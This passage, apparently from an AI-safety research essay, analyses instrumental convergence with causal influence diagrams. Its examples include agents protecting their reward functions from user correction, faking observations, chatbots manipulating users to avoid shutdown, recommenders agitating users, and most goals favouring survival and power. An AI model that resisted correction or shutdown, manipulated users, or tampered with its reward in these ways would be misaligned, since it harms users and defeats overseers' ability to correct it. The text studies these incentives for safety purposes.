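| The agent plans as if its present function will govern every later choice | five rocks, worth 5 | four rocks, worth 4 |

The agent in the first row goes round the user. If it took that route but had the reward function that results from passing, it would later move four diamonds, and the value would fall from 4 to 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the later reward function. The path runs from the present decision to that function, then to the later choice, the objects in the goal area, and reward as measured by the present function.

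The agent in the second row passes the user. In its plan, the later function has no effect on the later choice, so a different function would leave the value at 5, and there is no control incentive. The plan is mistaken, because the user corrects the function and the agent moves five diamonds, but the designers intended this mistake.

Everitt and colleagues reach the same result for their own grid. They call the first kind of agent "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where "TI" stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to change plans when the reward function changes. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the special squares, and it gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user or touch the special squares, and it gathers diamonds.

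Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent's design, even among agents that judge the future by their present goal. Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that plans for its later self's choices. Existing learning algorithms may differ in this respect. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning estimates it from the best action available next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. They regard neither design as always better, because a TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets its user change it.

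Even for TI-considering agents, Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that preservation is the *only* instrumental goal they may have for their reward function. The function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will develop. The rewards it assigns must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has at the time.

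These assumptions correspond closely to the exceptions Omohundro allowed. If an agent visibly comes to value retribution in order to deter attackers, its utility function isn't private, because others respond to it. A function that takes up too much storage isn't private either, because it takes resources the agent could use for something else. A utility function that refers to its own stored contents violates the assumption about rewards. The assumption about information adds a case Omohundro didn't list, in which an agent might alter its function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

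"Preserve" also has a weak meaning here, which requires only that every policy that is optimal under the new function was also optimal under the old one. Doubling every reward would count as preservation, because it wouldn't affect what the agent does.

### Protecting the measurement of success

For Omohundro's drive to protect the measurement of utility, the variable is the relationship between the true state of the world and the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. Its reward is the number of diamonds it observes in the goal area, so it gets the most by filling its view with fakes and then going there. As before, there is a path through the variable, and the agent has an incentive to corrupt the measurement that Omohundro expected agents to protect.

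Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to distort the picture is partly offset if the agent also relies on the reward function's camera to find its way, because it then has a reason to keep the picture accurate. It no longer has that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

A proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard comes closer to the agent Omohundro described. It bases rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. But this may give the agent an incentive to control another variable, the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 and not state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first and the reward function stayed the same, the agent would get rewards for the opposite behaviour.

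A TI-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, or to ensure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no such goal if its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists preserving a predictive model as a separate subgoal. It can conflict with a subgoal they both list, because a TI-considering agent might resist an upgrade that would improve its predictions.

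### Knowledge and self-improvement

Information about the world is useful to an agent only if it can affect a later decision. In their 2019 paper on intervention incentives, Everitt and colleagues distinguished the variables an agent has an incentive to observe from those it has an incentive to control. Acquiring knowledge involves both incentives, since the agent acts now to observe something later.

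For example, an agent scores 1 if it correctly guesses how a fair coin has landed, and it can look at the coin before guessing. If it looks and guesses what it saw, it scores 1. If it doesn't look, its expected score is 1/2. Its expected score would also be 1/2 if it looked but the observation were blank, so there is a control incentive on the observation. An agent certain to guess heads whatever it saw would have no such incentive.

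Everitt and colleagues give a general rule for such cases in their work on reward tampering. If every path from an observation to utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else. In the coin example, the agent has no reason to make the observation show heads when the coin shows tails.

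They apply the rule to agents that try to learn the reward function their designers intended and treat what the user tells them as evidence about it. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it trusts the user's corrections. Designers usually want this, but the same incentive could lead an agent to interrogate a user forcefully about their preferences.

Self-improvement is harder to represent. An optimal policy already makes the best possible choice for every observation, so better reasoning could not improve it. One way to include self-improvement is to treat it as a kind of knowledge. For example, a faster computer could finish a calculation before the agent has to act, and the result would be an extra observation.

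The other option is to treat the later self as a machine in the environment, with a variable for the quality of its program. The path then runs from the present decision to the program's quality, to the later choice, and to utility, which is the same structure as the TI-considering agent's path through its future reward function. A single decision to rewrite the software could affect both the program's quality and the reward function, which is how a graph would show the botched self-improvement that Omohundro warned of.

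### Incentives when there are several decisions

The examples with money and the coin each involve two decisions, but the definition of a control incentive covers only one. Carey and his co-authors extend it by fixing a rule for every decision except the one in question. The other decisions then behave like ordinary variables, and the original definition applies. The answer can depend on which rules one fixes, so they distinguish four versions of an incentive at a given decision:

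- **A-pre-optimal:** the incentive is present whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions.
- **A-optimal:** it is present under every policy that is optimal overall.
- **E-optimal:** it is present under at least one policy that is optimal overall.
- **E-pre-optimal:** it is present under at least one policy, optimal or not.

"A" stands for "all" and "E" for "exists". Each version implies the ones below it. If no path leads from the decision through the variable to a utility, none of the four can hold.

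Their example is a combination lock that opens only if the agent enters 9 twice. Opening it gives a utility of 1. If the first digit is 9, there is a control incentive on the second, because any digit other than 9 would lower the utility from 1 to 0. There is no such incentive if the first digit is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. Every optimal policy enters 9 first, so the incentive is A-optimal but not A-pre-optimal.

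The chatbot that maximizes talking time, now free to obey or not, provides examples of the other three versions. The first is its incentive, when deciding whether to carry on, to keep running. Whatever its first decision was, carrying on gives *T* = 1 and shutting down gives 0, so the incentive is A-pre-optimal.

The chatbot can have an incentive to influence the user's request. If it knows what the user wants and can reverse any request, it can score 1 every time in two ways. It can ignore all requests, or it can obey them after making sure that nobody asks it to stop. The request matters only under the second policy, so the incentive is E-optimal but not A-optimal.

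Finally, suppose manipulation is less effective. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a manipulated person may not request shutdown even though they would prefer it. If manipulation has no effect on contented users and persuades half of the others to stay, an obedient chatbot runs with probability 3/4 if it manipulates users and 1/2 if it doesn't, so it has an incentive to influence their requests. But a chatbot that ignored the requests would run with probability 1. Since every optimal policy ignores them, the incentive is only E-pre-optimal.

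| Variable | Strongest version that holds |
|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot keeps running | A-pre-optimal |
| Second digit of the lock | A-optimal |
| User's request, if manipulation always works | E-optimal |
| User's request, if manipulation works on half of those who want to leave | E-pre-optimal |

Omohundro's reasoning about resources and knowledge fits the A-optimal version best, because he assumes that an agent will make good use of what it acquires. The money and the observation of the coin both carry an A-optimal incentive, but neither carries an A-pre-optimal one, since an agent could always waste the money or ignore the coin.

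The weakest version still matters for safety. Developers who force a chatbot to obey prevent it from following the policy that would maximize its talking time. In the last row of the table, an analysis limited to optimal policies would find no incentive to influence requests, but the obedient chatbot has one.

### Rationality and efficiency

Two of Omohundro's items describe how an agent chooses, so no variable stands for them. The first is becoming rational, which Omohundro expects to result from self-improvement (*Rational agents have universal drives*). In an influence model, the analyst assumes rationality by considering only optimal policies, rather than treating it as an effect of the agent's decision. This leaves out the time and computing power an agent would need to work out those policies.

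The second item is using resources efficiently. In the machine example, the money and the output are both variables, but efficiency depends on how the agent turns one into the other. An agent that earns the money and then works by hand has as much money to start with as one that hires the machine, but it produces 3 units instead of 10. The two agents differ only in their policy for the second day. The traveller who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago is a similar case. The traveller's city each day could be a variable, but the waste lies in the pattern of choices.

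A modeller can get round this by treating the agent's later self as a machine. "Rational" is then a possible value of its program variable, and "efficient" a possible value of a hardware variable, but these are the same subgoals as self-improvement and better technology. The agent making the present decision is still assumed to be rational, so control incentives can't provide evidence for or against Omohundro's claim that AI systems will become more rational over time.

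## How the result depends on the chosen graph

A path missing from a graph rules out a control incentive in every model with that graph, but people can draw different graphs of the same machine. Carey and his co-authors give an example that they credit to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

### One learner, two drawings

The example concerns Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *d*) of the reward to expect from decision *d* in state *s*, corrects the estimate with experience, and picks the decision with the highest estimate. Suppose it makes a single decision *D*, which affects the next state *N*, which in turn affects the reward *R*. One modeller regards the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward. Another regards the agent as the part of the program that looks up the estimates and maximizes *V*, the estimate for the chosen decision:

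```
Drawing 1:   D → N → R             utility: R
Drawing 2:   D → N → R,   D → V    utility: V = q(s, D)
```

Suppose a recommender can show calm posts (*D* = 0) or inflammatory ones (*D* = 1). Inflammatory posts leave the user agitated (*N* = 1), and an agitated user clicks ten times instead of four, so *R* = 4 + 6*N*. After enough training, the recommender estimates *R* as 4 for calm posts and 10 for inflammatory ones, so it shows the inflammatory ones.

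The first drawing has a control incentive on the user's state, because the reward would be 4 instead of 10 if the program showed the same posts but the user stayed calm. In the second drawing, *V* is the table's entry for inflammatory posts, which is 10 whatever happens to the user. No path leads from *N* to *V*, so there is no control incentive, and the user's agitation is only a side effect. The program and the user are the same in both drawings, however. Carey and his co-authors warn that any harmful influence on the next state may still be closely fitted to the program's objective.

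If agitated users clicked only once, training would have set the estimate for inflammatory posts to 1, and the program would show calm posts. The recommender therefore agitates people *because* agitated people click more. This differs from an ordinary side effect, such as a robot scuffing the floor. The robot would take the same route whatever the scuffs did to the floor, as long as they didn't affect its reward.

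The second drawing still accurately describes what the finished program responds to, because once training has stopped, a change in how users react would not alter the table or the program's choice. The drawing leaves out the process that filled in the table.

### Leaving out and merging variables

The two drawings differ in what the utility is. A modeller can also keep the decision and the utility the same and choose different variables between them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to tell which parts of a system are agents, works through one example of this and leaves the general case to later research. The arguments and examples below are not from that paper, but they need little more than the definitions.

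In a graph with one decision, leaving out a variable *B* does not change the result of the path test for the variable *X* under study, as long as *B* is not the decision, a utility or *X* itself. With *B* gone, its parents affect its children directly, so the modeller draws an arrow from each parent to each child. The path *D* → *B* → *X* → *U* becomes *D* → *X* → *U*. Each new arrow replaces a two-step route through *B*, so every path through *B* remains in a shortened form and no new connections appear.

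The full model may still go wrong if *B* affects both *X* and *U*. Suppose a robot can put out a solar panel (*D* = 1) or not (*D* = 0), and the sun shines (*B* = 1) on half of all days. The robot collects charge only if the sun shines on the panel, so *X* = *D* × *B*. It can sell the charge only on the same day and only if it is cloudy, so *U* = *X* × (1 − *B*). Since the robot never has charge on a cloudy day, *U* is always 0 and there is no control incentive on the charge.

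A modeller might instead leave out the weather and record only that the panel yields charge on half of all days and that buyers want charge on half of all days. The chance factors in a structural causal influence model are independent by definition, so the modeller would calculate that putting out the panel earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average. With the charge it would have without the panel, the robot would earn 0, so the model has a control incentive that the real robot lacks. A missing path rules out the incentive even when there is a hidden common cause like the weather, because the argument holds for each combination of chance factors separately, whether or not they are independent.

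Merging variables can change the result of the path test itself. Suppose a shop's program chooses which adverts to show a customer. The adverts affect the customer's mood *X* but not the customer's income *Z*. Sales depend on income and on the adverts but not on mood. Neither *X* nor *Z* lies on a path from the decision to the utility:

```
Separate:   D → X,   Z → U,   D → U
Merged:     D → M → U,        D → U
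```

If the modeller replaces mood and income with a single variable *M*, "the customer's condition", a path runs from the adverts through *M* to sales. The merged graph admits a control incentive because it also fits models in which adverts change people's incomes. In the shop's case, giving *M* the value it would have had under other adverts changes only the customer's mood, so sales stay the same and there is no control incentive.

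Mistakes of this kind are false positives. Merging variables never removes a path, so if the merged variable fails the path test, each of its parts would fail too. Splitting a variable can therefore rule out an instrumental control incentive on some of its parts.

Some variables cannot be merged. In a 2021 diagram by Everitt and colleagues, a recommender observes a model of the user's original opinions, and its posts help produce the user's influenced opinions. A single "opinions" variable would both affect the posts and be affected by them, and influence diagrams cannot contain such loops.

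Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. If a graph has one variable for a battery's charge and another for whether the battery is empty, testing for a control incentive on the second could require a battery that is both fully charged and empty.

### Why the arrows must be causal

Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. Finding the best decision only requires predicting what would follow from each policy, and a diagram can be used for that even if some of its arrows don't match real causes. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues explain why such a diagram can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives.

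They compare two diagrams of the same situation, only one of which has an arrow from *X* to *U*. A simple pair of models has the property they describe. In the first, *X* copies the decision and *U* copies *X*, while in the second, *X* and *U* both copy the decision. All three variables are equal in both models under any policy, so no one could distinguish the models using records of the agent's behaviour and its results.

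An intervention can distinguish the two models. The agent chooses 1 because that gives the highest utility. Setting *X* to 0, the value it would have under the other choice, would lower *U* to 0 in the first model but leave it at 1 in the second, so only the first has a control incentive on *X*. If *X* does affect *U*, anyone who relies on the diagram without the arrow will wrongly rule out the incentive, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

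In the 1990s, Heckerman and Shachter proposed a weaker standard under which both diagrams count as causal, because everything that responds to the decision is downstream of it. Everitt and colleagues need the stronger standard, under which every arrow matches a real cause. They give a second pair of diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow. These also predict the same results under every policy, but only the correct diagram shows that a certain variable could influence the agent's decision under every optimal policy.

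Anyone who uses the path test must therefore know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues reply that all causal models require this, and that the structure often follows from the designers' choices. A programmer who calculates a reward from clicks knows that clicks affect the reward. Carey and his co-authors consider the approach ideal when experts know what affects what but not by how much. Experts who know too little cannot draw the graph. Researchers with abundant experimental data may not need one, because they could measure the properties they care about directly.

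This reply works best for the parts of a system that someone designed. The programmer may not know whether posts change a user's opinions, because that depends on people. The reply also does not help with Christiano's example. An engineer who knows every line of the Q-learning program could still draw either graph, because the code does not determine whether the "agent" is the whole learning system or only the part that looks up estimates.

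### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose to settle such questions by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If experimenters raise the probability of slipping to 0.75 and let the mouse learn this, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left.

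To generalize this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a companion called its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The other mechanisms in the example are the probability of slipping and the probability that the cheese is on the right. For each pair of mechanisms, the experimenters change one and see whether the other responds, holding the rest fixed.

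They then repeat the experiments with some causal links cut. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese's likely location changes, so getting the cheese is the utility. The mouse stops adapting once its choice has no effects, so its choice is the decision.

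Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct graph under certain assumptions. For example, the agents must choose optimally after every change and break ties in a fixed way, and the experimenters must be able to set each mechanism freely. The agents must also have a chance to learn about the changes. A trained program that has stopped learning can't do so, so it generally doesn't count as an agent on its own, but the program and its training process together do. Considered together, the recommender and its training process respond to how agitation affects clicks, as the first drawing implies.

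Kenton and colleagues discuss a version of Christiano's example in which an *actor* chooses an action and a *critic* estimates the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, while the critic's utility increases as that estimate gets closer to the actual reward. Christiano had questioned incentive analysis because a modeller could reasonably decide not to treat the actor as an agent. Under the path test, there would then be no control incentive on the state or the reward, although the system is plainly trying to influence both.

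The experiments instead identify two agents. The critic responds to changes in how actions affect the state, but the actor does not if the critic's rule stays the same. The definition of a control incentive covers only one agent, so Kenton and colleagues call for a new concept that captures the joint influence of the actor and the critic. For the moment, they recover the expected result with a coarser graph that contains only the action, the state and the reward. This graph has one agent, and the state and the reward both pass the path test. The change in result does not contradict the rule that leaving out a variable doesn't affect the test, because the coarser graph leaves out both original utilities and makes the reward the utility.

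The experiments can also reveal dependences that an influence diagram can't show. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. The user's influenced opinions then have no path to the utility. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fitted the model to data on past users, a change in how posts affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user, but the diagram looks the same whether or not the engineers follow this advice.

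Kenton and colleagues conclude that modellers can trust the path test only if no non-decision variable has a mechanism that is affected by other mechanisms. This condition also rules out the second drawing of the Q-learner, because the utility in that drawing comes from a table of estimates that training fitted to the effect of the user's state on clicks.

### Which variables to start from

The method still needs a list of variables already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post that summarizes the paper, Carey doubts that physical systems come with such a division. He asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He suspects these questions have no objectively right answers, and thinks the definition shows how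 hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that evolution in a different world would have given humans different spinal reflexes, so he regards a reflex as the result of a decision by evolution. He added that the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables comes naturally when the same situation repeats. The paper's example is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule for picking in the second round depends on what it picked and received in the first. The modeller leaves out the first round's pick and reward, then merges each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round. In the resulting graph, the algorithm's rule responds to how rewards arise. A change to a mechanism then applies in every round, while a change to an ordinary variable applies in only one.

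This answers only part of Carey's objection, because someone still has to choose the ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. If the graph includes all three, their method labels the blueprint as the decision and the correctness of the reading as the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the reading. Each label is reasonable, but whether the thermometer is a means or an end depends on what else is in the graph. Bostrom's distinction between instrumental and final goals depends on the choice of variables in the same way.

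In the comments on the post, zac_kenton expects that coarser variables would not change whether a system contains any agent, though he has no results to support this. He accepts that they can change how many agents it contains and which variables are decisions and utilities. Carey and his co-authors later wrote that researchers still need to understand how such methods depend on what counts as a mechanism.

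### Worlds without a fixed graph

In some situations, no single graph fits. Everitt and colleagues concede that causal diagrams do not easily represent causal relationships that change as events unfold. Carey and his co-authors suggest that a probability tree, in which each event leads to its own set of later possibilities, would work better in some of these cases.

Suppose an agent decides whether an engineer or a manager speaks first at a meeting, and the first speaker's opinion influences the second's. Because either person could go first, a single graph would need arrows in both directions between their opinions, which would form a loop. The modeller can avoid the loop by using separate variables for each person's opinion before and after each speech. But most of the earlier opinions then have arrows to most of the later ones, so the path test can rule out very little.

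Another problem is that an agent's policy can have effects that its actions do not. For example, Omohundro describes an agent that deters attackers by valuing retribution. It retaliates only after an attack, so the graph has no arrow from the retaliation to the attack, and the path test rules out a control incentive on whether the attack happens.

Kenton and colleagues describe a game with the same structure. One player's choice affects only the other player's utility, but the first player's decision *rule* can affect the second player's rule, and through it the first player's own utility. Their method misclassifies the first player's decision and utility as ordinary variables. A modeller can represent such cases by making the choice of a visible policy the decision and adding an arrow from it to the other player, but only after noticing that others will respond to the policy.

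### How serious the dependence is

Informal arguments about instrumental convergence also depend on a choice of model, but the formal account makes that choice explicit. The claim that resources would help an agent is causal, and Bostrom's thesis assumes that someone has already identified the agent and its final goal. People who asked in plain English whether the recommender *wants* its users to be agitated could reach either of the answers that the two graphs give, and they might not notice that they were talking about different agents.

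Incentive analysis depends more on the modeller's choices than causal modelling in general does, and Everitt and colleagues understate this difference when they compare the two. An ordinary causal model contains no decisions or utilities. In incentive analysis the modeller must also choose where to put these labels, and in Christiano's example a different choice removes the incentive without changing the machine. This matters for safety because the path test gives a definite answer only when it rules an incentive out. Developers who want to show that their system has no incentive to manipulate users should therefore check that the path is still missing when the graph treats the program and its training as one agent, with the training reward as its utility.

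## Whether a control incentive holds for most goals

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents with many different goals, but a control incentive belongs to one agent with one goal. So even if a graph represents a system correctly and contains a path from the decision through a variable to the utility, it may be unclear what the path implies about agents in general.

### Three claims about incentives

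The sentence "agents have an incentive to control whether they keep running" could mean any of the following:

- The graph admits the incentive, because at least one model with that graph has it.
- A particular model has the incentive, because it is present under every optimal policy in that model.
- The incentive is convergent, because it is present for most of the goals an agent could have in that environment.

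In the definition, "every optimal policy" means every way of maximizing the one utility function in the model. The definition therefore doesn't specify how many other goals would produce the incentive.

Suppose the chess robot with the off switch wanted to play as few games as possible, with the graph and the environment unchanged. When the operator approached, the robot would leave the switch unguarded and play no games. If it left the switch unguarded but kept running, as it would have if it had guarded the switch, it would play ten. This robot therefore has a control incentive on whether it runs, just as the robot that likes chess does, but it does best when it is off. Most goals could produce an incentive to control the same variable without favouring the same value of it, and Omohundro's claim is about which value they favour.

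### How often a path brings an incentive

Carey and his co-authors write that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when a graph contains a path that permits one. They suggest adapting an argument about probabilities in graphs. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013, first published in 1995), Meek studied graphs in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Two connected variables in such a graph can still be statistically independent if their connections happen to cancel out. For example, a medicine might raise blood pressure by one route and lower it by exactly as much by another. Probabilities are "faithful" to the graph if the only independencies they contain are those the graph requires.

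Meek showed that each accidental independence holds only if the probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation that some probabilities violate. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the space of all probabilities, just as a line has zero area. Since a graph has only finitely many possible accidental independences, their solutions together still have zero volume. Probabilities drawn from a smooth distribution are therefore unfaithful with probability zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the point to networks that can't be described by a finite list of numbers. It shows that there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and that any distribution close enough to a faithful one is also faithful.

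The argument does carry over to control incentives, at least in models with one decision and finitely many possible values for each variable except the utilities. The following steps come from no source:

1. Let a chance factor determine how each variable responds to its parents, with a probability for every possible response. Let the utility be any number for each combination of its parents' values.
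2. Pick a context, the decision *d\** that the agent takes in it, and an alternative *d*. The difference between the nested counterfactual utility and the actual expected utility, multiplied by the probability of the context, is a polynomial in these probabilities and utilities.
3. If a path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility, the polynomial is not zero everywhere. The copying model that proves the second half of the path test is one case where it is not.
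4. The difference is therefore zero only on a set of zero volume. There are finitely many contexts and pairs of decisions, and exact ties between decisions also have zero volume, so almost every model with the path has the incentive.

"Almost every" is weaker than it sounds. People often build systems in which some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, such as an operator who always gives up before reaching the switch, and a smooth distribution never produces those. The result also counts any incentive, however small. The robot that could sell its solar charge only on cloudy days had no control incentive on the charge. If its panel collected 1% of its usual charge on those days, there would be an incentive, but putting out the panel would earn an average of only 0.005. Meek similarly concluded that, for people who infer networks from data, the interesting problems concern near violations of faithfulness.

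The argument varies the environment and the goal together. To support Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals, it would have to vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed.

### Drawing the goal at random

In a small invented model where only the goal varies, the agent chooses *D* = 0 or *D* = 1, the variable *X* equals *D*, and the utility is *U* = *aX* + *bD*. The number *a* is how much the agent likes or dislikes *X*, and *b* is how much it likes or dislikes everything else about choosing 1. Both are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero.

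Choosing 1 gives a utility of *a* + *b* and choosing 0 gives 0, so the agent chooses 1 if *a* + *b* is positive. If it chose 1 but *X* were 0, its utility would be *b* instead of *a* + *b*. If it chose 0 but *X* were 1, its utility would be *a* instead of 0. Either way, the two sides of the definition differ by *a*. The probability that *a* is exactly 0 is zero, so there is a control incentive on *X* with probability 1.

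Goals differ in which value of *X* they favour: half favour *X* = 1 and half favour *X* = 0. How often the agent gets the value it favours depends on how the signs and magnitudes of *a* and *b* compare. They have opposite signs half the time, and when they do, each is equally likely to have the larger magnitude.

| | Share of goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* have the same sign | 1/2 | The agent gets the *X* it favours, but would make the same choice if *X* did not matter to it |
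| Opposite signs, *a* larger | 1/4 | The agent gets the *X* it favours, and makes its choice because of *X* |
| Opposite signs, *b* larger | 1/4 | The agent gets the *X* it does not favour |

In a quarter of cases, the best decision moves *X* in the wrong direction, as when the robot takes the fast road and wears out its tyres. The agent intends to influence *X* in only a quarter of cases, under either form of intent. But the incentive is present for all of these goals except a set of probability zero, so its presence is a poor guide to what the agent will try to bring about.

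The numbers *a* and *b* also help show where Thorstad disagrees with people who expect AI systems to disempower humanity. Let *X* be power and let *b* be negative, representing the harm done in acquiring it. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could make an agent accept this harm. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent assigns far too little disvalue to some types of human disempowerment, so *b* is too close to zero. In "rapid swamping", it values other goals so strongly that progress on them outweighs the disvalue of disempowerment, so *a* is very large. He argues that ordinary misalignment, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, need not be nearly this severe. The agent would have a control incentive on power in all of these cases.

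Not every environment produces a control incentive for nearly every goal. Suppose a robot can go on a trip with a spare battery (*D* = *X* = 1) or stay at home without one (*D* = *X* = 0). The distance it travels is *Y* = *D*(1 + *X*), and its utility is *cY*, where *c* is equally likely to be positive or negative. If *c* is positive, the robot goes on the trip. It would travel 1 unit instead of 2 without the spare battery, so it has a control incentive on the battery. If *c* is negative, the robot stays at home, where having the battery would leave the distance at 0, so it has no control incentive. Only half of the goals therefore produce one.

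### When everything goes through one variable

A stronger result is available if *X* is a *bottleneck*, meaning that every directed path from the decision to a utility passes through *X*. It also comes from no source, but the proof is short. Hold the chance factors fixed, keep the agent's actual decision, and set *X* to the value it would have had under *d*. The actual decision can still affect other variables, but those effects could reach the utility only through *X*, which now has the value that *d* would have given it. The utility is therefore the same as if the agent had simply chosen *d*:

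```
U_{X_d} = U_d
```

So giving *X* the value it would have under a worse decision reduces the agent's utility by exactly as much as making that decision. There is a control incentive on *X* under every optimal policy if some decision is worse than the best one in at least one context, and none if all decisions are equally good in every context. There is therefore a control incentive on a bottleneck for every goal for which the choice matters, and this requires no assumption about how common each goal is.

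The change in *X* can never raise expected utility here, because no alternative decision is better than an optimal one. This rules out the worn tyres and the expensive charge. Both forms of intent also apply to a bottleneck whenever an alternative is worse. But the result does not determine which value of *X* the agent wants, since it holds for both *U* = *X* and *U* = −*X*.

The set of all variables that the decision directly affects is always a bottleneck, so an agent has an incentive to control "the state of the world after its action" whenever its choice matters. The result is informative only when *X* is something narrower, such as survival or money.

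Survival is a bottleneck for Carey and Everitt's chatbot when it decides whether to carry on, because that decision affects talking time only through whether the chatbot keeps running. The same would hold for any goal that depended only on whether the chatbot runs and on facts its decision can't change. Survival is not a bottleneck for the chess robot, because guarding the switch also takes time away from chess. It would not be one either for an agent that could start a factory and then shut down while the factory kept working.

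Money is a bottleneck for a trader choosing between two funds that differ only in their returns. It is not a bottleneck for the agent that can spend the day either earning money to buy a machine or working, because the day's work produces output directly. Money is also not a bottleneck in Thorstad's bank robbery example, because he also cares about other people.

In practice, a variable may carry most of the effect without carrying all of it. This can be worked out in the model with *a* and *b* if both numbers have normal distributions centred on zero. The share of goals for which *X* moves the wrong way is then

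```
(1/π) × arctan(spread of b / spread of a)
```

where "spread" means standard deviation. With equal spreads this is 1/4, as before. If the spread of *b* is a tenth of the spread of *a*, it falls to about 3%. Agents would then usually get the *X* they favour, but half of them would still favour a low *X*. A claim that most goals favour survival or resources needs some further reason why one value is more useful than the other.

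### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

Tarsney finds such a reason in the options that power gives an agent. His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome, and their goals are utility functions over those outcomes. He represents ignorance about the goal with three conditions on how likely different utility functions are. The conditions are that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a function equally likely, that every region of possible functions has positive probability, and that functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero.

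He then considers a choice between two situations, one of which ranks higher in some respect, such as power. A preference for the higher-ranked situation is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true under every way of drawing goals that meets his conditions.

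In the first model with *a* and *b*, the control incentive is present with probability 1, so its presence meets the absolute standard. A preference for *X* = 1 has probability 1/2, so it meets only the weak standard.

For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a larger set of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. He proves the following results for four ways of making "larger" precise:

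| The more powerful situation offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| The same, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and possibly more | Weak |
| Such a copy, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Strict |

Extra lotteries make no difference to an agent that wouldn't use them, so having more of them is not enough for absolute convergence. Relabelling weakens the result further, because the extra lotteries may be useful only to agents that would have chosen that situation anyway.

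Survival fits this scheme if we assume, as Tarsney does with what he calls "a modicum of idealization", that a running agent could, by doing nothing, get whatever would happen after its destruction. Together with the bottleneck result, this assumption implies that any control incentive over survival favours continuing to run. Suppose a decision affects only whether the agent runs. A running agent can bring about any of *n* outcomes, while stopping the agent leads to one particular outcome among them. If no two outcomes tie, the symmetry of the draw means that this default outcome is the agent's favourite with probability 1/*n*. In that case, the agent gets the same utility either way and has no control incentive. Otherwise, it has an incentive to keep running. With ten outcomes, 90% of goals therefore favour survival and none favours stopping. If stopping the agent instead leads to a lottery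 in which every outcome is possible, survival is better for every goal that is not indifferent between all outcomes.

This calculation assumes that survival requires no sacrifice. Tarsney shows that some sacrifices would not matter. If the more powerful situation has room to improve in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach it, though how small depends on the agent. He makes a similar case for information, which an agent can always ignore if getting it requires no sacrifice. His case for money, energy and computing power is more tentative, because few resources help with everything.

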